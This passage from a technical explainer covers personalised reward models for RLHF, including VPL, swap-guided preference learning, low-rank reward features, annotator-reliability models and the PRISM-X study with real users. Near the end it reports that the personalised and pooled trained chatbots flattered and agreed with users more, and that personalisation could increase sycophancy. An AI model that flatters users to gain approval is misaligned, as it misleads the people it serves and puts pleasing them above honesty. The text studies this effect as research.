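where κ is a positive number. The first term favours vectors that help to predict a person's choices. The second limits how far the encoder can move a person's vector from the common starting distribution, so that it doesn't memorise individual training examples. Computing the probability of the data exactly would require averaging over every possible v, which is too expensive.

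The training data must link several comparisons from the same annotator. The encoder then produces a vector from a new user's answers to a few questions, without further training. Poddar and colleagues compare their language experiments to a survey of two to eight questions.

The choice of questions affects how many a user must answer. In the running example, suppose developers know the three possible rankings and users make no mistakes. If the first question compares A and B, it identifies the 60% who rank A first. The other 40% need a second question, comparing B and C, so the average is 1.4 questions. Starting with B and C would take 1.9 on average, because 90% of people give the same answer, so they need a second question. VPL can choose the questions with the most expected information about v. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

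Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language with simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user always preferred the response that scored higher on one quality. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices when there were two types of user and 61.5% when there were four. A standard BTL reward model predicted 49.8% and 53.5%, and distributional preference learning did no better. With Llama-2-7B and two types of user, VPL reached 76.4% and BTL 47.2%, in one training run each.

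These gains are larger than a developer should expect on ordinary data, because the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. If two types of users judge the same pairs and always disagree, any single ranking is right exactly half the time. If they disagreed on only 20% of pairs and both methods were perfect on the rest, the single reward would be right 90% of the time, and a method that was right on 75% of the disputed pairs would reach 95%.

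### Different reward scales for different users

Training a policy for many users raises another problem, because the BTL loss can give their rewards very different scales. Suppose the fitted reward gap between two responses is 5 points for one user and 0.5 for another, perhaps because the first chose more consistently. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and the KL weight is β = 1, the trained policy gives the first user their preferred response 99% of the time and the second user theirs only 62% of the time, even though the second user may care just as much.

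Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the predicted probability that the response beats a random alternative:

s(a,v) = the average over c of σ(r(a,v) − r(c,v))

This is the right-hand side of the equation in Step 2 of the Borda proof. So if the fit is unrestricted and exact, and the alternatives come from the candidate distribution, s(a,v) is the Borda count of a among people with latent vector v. The new scores keep each user's ranking but always lie between 0 and 1. In the example with two responses, the gaps become 0.49 and 0.12, so their ratio falls from 10 to about 4.

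The rescaling improved the policies in simulated maze and robot tasks. However, the spacing of the new scores, like the Borda count, depends on which alternatives developers include. Adding copies of a response can change how strongly the policy favours one answer over another, even for a single user.

### When the latent vector carries no information

VPL can also stop using the latent vector. If the encoder gives everyone the same standard normal distribution, the KL term is zero and v is random noise. The reward network learns to ignore the noise, which leaves the encoder with almost no signal to learn from. VPL then again learns a single reward for everybody, which follows the Borda count of the whole population under the theorem's conditions.

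In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure, which they call posterior collapse, in their own tests of VPL. With four simulated user types, it occurred for both language models and all three values of κ they tried. They suggest that noisy comparisons of complicated texts are hard to compress into a vector, and that the reward network can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. The KL term can't be the whole explanation, because with two user types, collapse occurred only at the smallest κ.

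To detect the problem, the researchers reversed all of a user's choices and gave the result to the encoder. When VPL worked, the mean of v changed sign and its variance stayed about the same. When it collapsed, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds a loss that encourages the first pattern:

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the imaginary opposite, and η sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the loss is zero when the means are opposite and the log-variances point the same way. SPL also lets v have a more complicated distribution and gives v more influence on the reward when v carries a strong signal.

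The table shows how often each method predicted a simulated user's choice with Llama-3.1-8B. In the pets dataset, two types of user agree on their favourite and least favourite animals but disagree about cats and dogs.

| Reward model | Pets | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
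| SPL | 100.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

SPL avoided collapse in every setting, but on the two harder datasets it improved on BTL by only 1.1 and 4.8 percentage points. These figures aren't comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, whose BTL reward scored about 50% with two types.

A vector that varies between users isn't necessarily useful either. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and two user types, VPL scored 62.0% when no part of the vector varied and 62.4% when 88% of its parts did. The BTL reward, which has no such vector, scored 62.3%. So developers need to check whether the vector improves predictions for held-out comparisons as well as whether it differs between people.

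### Shared components and personal weights

A simpler design applies to individuals the idea that Mukherjee and colleagues used for groups, with shared components and personal weights:

r(a,i) = w₁(i) × x₁(a) + w₂(i) × x₂(a) + …

Here x₁(a) and x₂(a) are the components of response a, and w₁(i) and w₂(i) are person i's weights. This idea has names such as low-rank reward modelling and reward features, as in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). Robotics researchers use the same linear form, and in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) the features can be hand-written, learned, or derived from the task by a language model.

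Developers can learn the components and the weights together by minimising the BTL loss on everybody's judgements. For a new user, they keep the components fixed and fit only the weights. This is logistic regression on the differences between the component values of the chosen and rejected responses, with just one weight to fit per component.

Suppose the components are accuracy and length, and the average person has weights of 1 and 0. A new user starts with these weights, and the loss includes a penalty of half the squared distance from the starting weights. The user then repeatedly chooses the shorter of two equally accurate responses whose lengths differ by 1. The fitted weight on length is −0.40 after one comparison and −1.18 after five. For this user, a response that is 1 unit shorter than another but 0.5 units less accurate still ranks lower after one comparison, but ranks higher after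 five.

The weight on accuracy doesn't change because none of the questions varied accuracy, even though the user might not care about it at all. *Asking Smarter Questions* addresses this problem by using information about which features the data leave undetermined. The robot uses this information to correct its initial estimate and direct the user's attention to those features in later questions.

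The penalty also has a drawback. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that limiting the size of the weights can make a linear reward contradict a preference even when there is only one annotator, so personal data alone doesn't guarantee that the model follows a person's ranking. The components may also leave out something that matters to the new user, and more comparisons can't add it while the components stay fixed. Nor do the components necessarily have a meaning that people can interpret. Doubling one component and halving everyone's weight on it leaves all rewards the same, and developers can also mix components without changing any prediction if they adjust the weights to match.

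### Context stated in words

Developers can also describe the context in the reward model's input, where they might state the criterion, such as harmlessness, or the user's aim. A sailor and a pupil preparing for an exam may need different answers to the same question about tides. Users can easily read and correct such a description, unlike a latent vector.

In the earlier experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, a reward model trained on one criterion did better on that criterion than the model trained on both. In principle, one model that received the criterion as an input could match each single-criterion model on its own criterion.

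But when a user asks for something dangerous, the two criteria favour different responses, and someone has to decide which one applies or how to weigh them. Stating the criterion lets others inspect and dispute that decision.

Describing a preference in words also leaves some of the context hidden. When two people ask for concise answers, one may mean a sentence and the other a page. A BTL reward model given only the word "concise" still combines their judgements by Borda count.

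Demographic descriptions can reveal even less about an annotator's preferences. *Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, reports that language models predict people's judgements poorly when a prompt gives only their demographic attributes, although training on such data improves the predictions. To see why a group label may help so little, suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer long answers. Guessing a person's preference from their group is right 60% of the time, whereas guessing from a single choice they made between a long and a short answer is right 80% of the time if people choose according to their usual preference 80% of the time.

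### Models of annotator reliability

Some models use the annotator's identity for a different purpose, which is to estimate how reliable each person is. They still assume that every response has one true score or that all responses have one true order. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that annotator i prefers a to b with probability

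q(i) × σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − q(i)) × ½

The method assumes that annotator i judges by the common scores with probability q(i) and otherwise chooses at random. It alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the annotators' reliabilities. If q(i) is currently 0.8 and the scores predict that *a* beats *b* 80% of the time, the estimated probability that the annotator made a real judgement is 86% if they chose *a*, but only 62% if they chose *b*. Annotators who often disagree with the current scores therefore lose influence. The researchers, two of whom worked for a company that provides such rankings, report more robust rankings than with standard BTL models.

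Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, instead multiply the score difference by annotator i's precision, γ(i), which gives σ(γ(i) × (r(a) − r(b))) if the choice curve is logistic. They prove that estimating each annotator's precision gives more precise scores than assuming everyone is equally reliable, provided that precision varies and the model is correct. In one example, they attribute couriers' disagreements about how hard a delivery route is to differences in expertise, which is plausible because a route does require some actual amount of effort.

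When people disagree about values, these models can increase the majority's influence. Suppose 80% of annotators always choose by one standard and 20% always choose the opposite. An ordinary BTL fit predicts that the majority's choice wins 80% of the time. With no penalty or prior, the model of Aczel and colleagues fits best when it gives everyone in the minority a reliability of zero. Only the majority's judgements then affect the fit, and they are unanimous, so the predicted win rate approaches 100%.

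A consistent dissenter and someone who flips a coin both get a reliability of zero here, because q(i) can't be negative. But over 20 pairs, the dissenter never agrees with the majority, while the coin flipper agrees about 10 times. A context-aware reward could learn the dissenter's preferences from these answers, but little from the coin flips.

In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) drop the BTL model and let the probability of a mistake vary freely between people and pairs. But they assume there is one true ranking, which each person is more likely than not to follow on every pair. Their method follows Kemeny's rule, so it would choose A, B, C in the running example. The guarantee that this is the true ranking wouldn't apply, because 40% of annotators consistently put A last.

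### A test with real people

The simulated users in the tests of VPL and SPL each follow a simple rule, and real people are less predictable. Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to PRISM, a dataset of preferences about chatbots, in 2023. When they returned in 2025, they talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which:

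- a generic model
- a model whose prompt described the user, through either demographic details or a summary of their preferences
- a model trained by DPO on everybody's pooled preferences
- a model trained by a personalised form of DPO

The personalised form adds ten learned vectors for each user to the model's input. It can build a user's representation as a weighted combination of shared ones, and it has a generic version for new users. The study tests personalised policies rather than reward models, but its comparison of personal and pooled training addresses the same question, because under ideal conditions DPO on pooled data also follows the Borda count.

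The participants first saw all four models' answers to the same prompt and chose their favourite. After a longer conversation with each model, they rated it from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen first | Rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three quarters of the rating gain from personalised training, and the remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant. In the initial choice, the personalised model's advantage was equivalent to winning about 53% of direct choices against the pooled model, and it fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. After the full conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first.

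Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share enough preferences for pooled training to help most of them. They also point out that the pooled model was trained on data from the same participants it was tested on. If those people returned with similar topics and styles, the model may already have adapted to them without being given their identities. The test therefore doesn't show that personal information has little value for people whose preferences are rare or missing in the training data.

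Answer length explains part of the results. First answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

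Ratings also depended on the type of description, averaging 52 for prompts with demographic details and 59 for prompts with summaries of preferences. Personalised training averaged 65. The prompts were tested on small open models and hadn't been carefully optimised, so the result may not apply to leading commercial systems. Better summaries might also help. Kirk and colleagues cite a method called PLUS, which uses reinforcement learning to write summaries of users and transfers well to the PRISM data.

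The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When these simulated users held their own conversations, they reproduced the overall ranking of the models almost perfectly, but they picked the same favourite as the real participant only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Showing them the real participant's conversations raised this to 40%. For comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

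The order in which simulated users saw the models also affected their rankings far too much. With their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 45% of trials and the last model best in 7%. A method can therefore look good on average with simulated users even if it fails at the main purpose of personalisation, which is to identify what a particular person wants.

### Limits of personalisation

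Eight comparisons are often too few to learn someone's preferences reliably. If a person would choose the longer answer half the time, the share observed in eight comparisons has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Shared components and latent vectors reduce this problem by using data from other people, but they work less well for someone who resembles nobody in the training data. Preferences may remain valid for some time. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

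More data about each person also means less privacy. Participants gave methods that use explicit feedback, such as ratings, an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking. A student's judgements about study advice might reveal their income even if the developer never asks for it, and a latent vector could store that information in a form the student can't read.

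Personalisation can also reinforce people's existing views. Suppose a political question has three answers, one favouring the left, one the right and one neutral. 40% of people rank them left, neutral, right, and another 40% rank them right, neutral, left. The remaining 20% put the neutral answer first and split evenly on the other two. The pooled Borda count puts the neutral answer first, with 0.567 against 0.467 for each of the others. If the reward is instead based on each person's own ranking, 80% of people get the answer that favours their side.

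PRISM-X found that both trained models flattered and agreed with users more than the untrained ones did. Participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after adjustment for length and other traits. A more accurate model of what someone prefers in the moment could therefore increase sycophancy. The study didn't measure effects on political views or follow people long enough to measure lasting effects.

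Personalisation also can't settle a disagreement when everyone must receive the same output, such as a public notice or a rule about which requests to refuse. Developers then have to combine the personal rewards. Averaging the raw BTL scores would give more weight to people whose choices were more consistent. Developers can instead convert each person's scores to win probabilities first, as Poddar and colleagues do. The average of the resulting personal Borda counts is the Borda count of the whole population, provided that everyone has the same candidate distribution. In the running example, B would come first again.
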